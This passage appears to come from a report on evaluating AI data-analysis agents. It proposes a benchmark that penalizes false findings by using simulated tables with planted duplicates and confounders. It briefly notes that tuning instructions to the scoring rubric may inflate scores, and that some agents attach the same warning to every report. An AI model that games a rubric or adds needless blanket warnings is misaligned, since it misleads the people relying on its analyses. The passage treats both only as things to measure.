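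With Gemini 3 Flash, the agent averaged 7.4 points on tables from unfamiliar subjects, and 8.5 after the researchers optimized its instructions. They used the same rubric to choose the instructions and to score the result, so some of the gain may come from fitting the instructions to the rubric. Neither score measures how many findings were true.

### What a benchmark for validity would need

Researchers have already built most of the parts of a benchmark for validity, but none of the benchmarks above puts them together.

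| Part | Where it exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Tables with no effect | Gunsilius and colleagues' simulated data | Tables with real effects mixed in, so that silence doesn't always win |
| A penalty for false claims | Zhu and colleagues' precision | A check against the data instead of the key |
| Planted duplicates | Wolff and Hulsebos's copied rows, and Dong's faulty tables | An open request in which the duplicates create a false finding |
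| Planted confounders | Du and colleagues' and Leban and colleagues' simulations | A request that doesn't hint at a causal problem |
| Graded wording | Wang and Yu's four grades | Use on agents' own reports |

P-Bench could supply questions about choosing a test, and CausalVerify could supply ways to check an estimated effect.

Simulated tables would make it possible to check claims that aren't in any key. Whoever writes the program that generates the rows knows which effects are real, so a scorer can test a claim against that program. The scorer would have to consider the wording first. Suppose the program gives both subscription plans the same true average spending, but the 50 annual customers in the table happen to have spent $60 more on average. Then:

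- "The 50 annual-plan customers in the table spent $60 more on average" is true.
- "Annual-plan customers spend more" is false, because it is about customers in general.
- "Moving customers to annual plans would raise spending" is false too, because the plan has no effect.

A key that lists only "no difference between plans" would probably mark all three wrong.

The benchmark should then report both the share of real effects found and the share of claims that are false. Agent B found all four planted insights, but 10 of its 14 claims (71%) were false. Suppose agent C found three of the four and made no false claims. InsightBench would rank B higher. If a true finding earns one point and a false one loses w points, B gets 4 − 10w and C gets 3, so C is better whenever w is more than 0.1. For most managers, the harm from acting on a false finding is far more than a tenth of the benefit of a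 true one.

Each faulty table should also have a copy without the duplicates or the confounder, to identify agents that add the same warning to every report.

The benchmark should run each agent several times on every table and compare the findings as well as the scores. Sahu and colleagues repeated their experiments five times and reported how much the average score varied. Similar scores can hide large differences in the findings. If two runs find opposite halves of the planted insights, both score 50%, so the agent appears perfectly consistent even though a manager would get a different report from each run.
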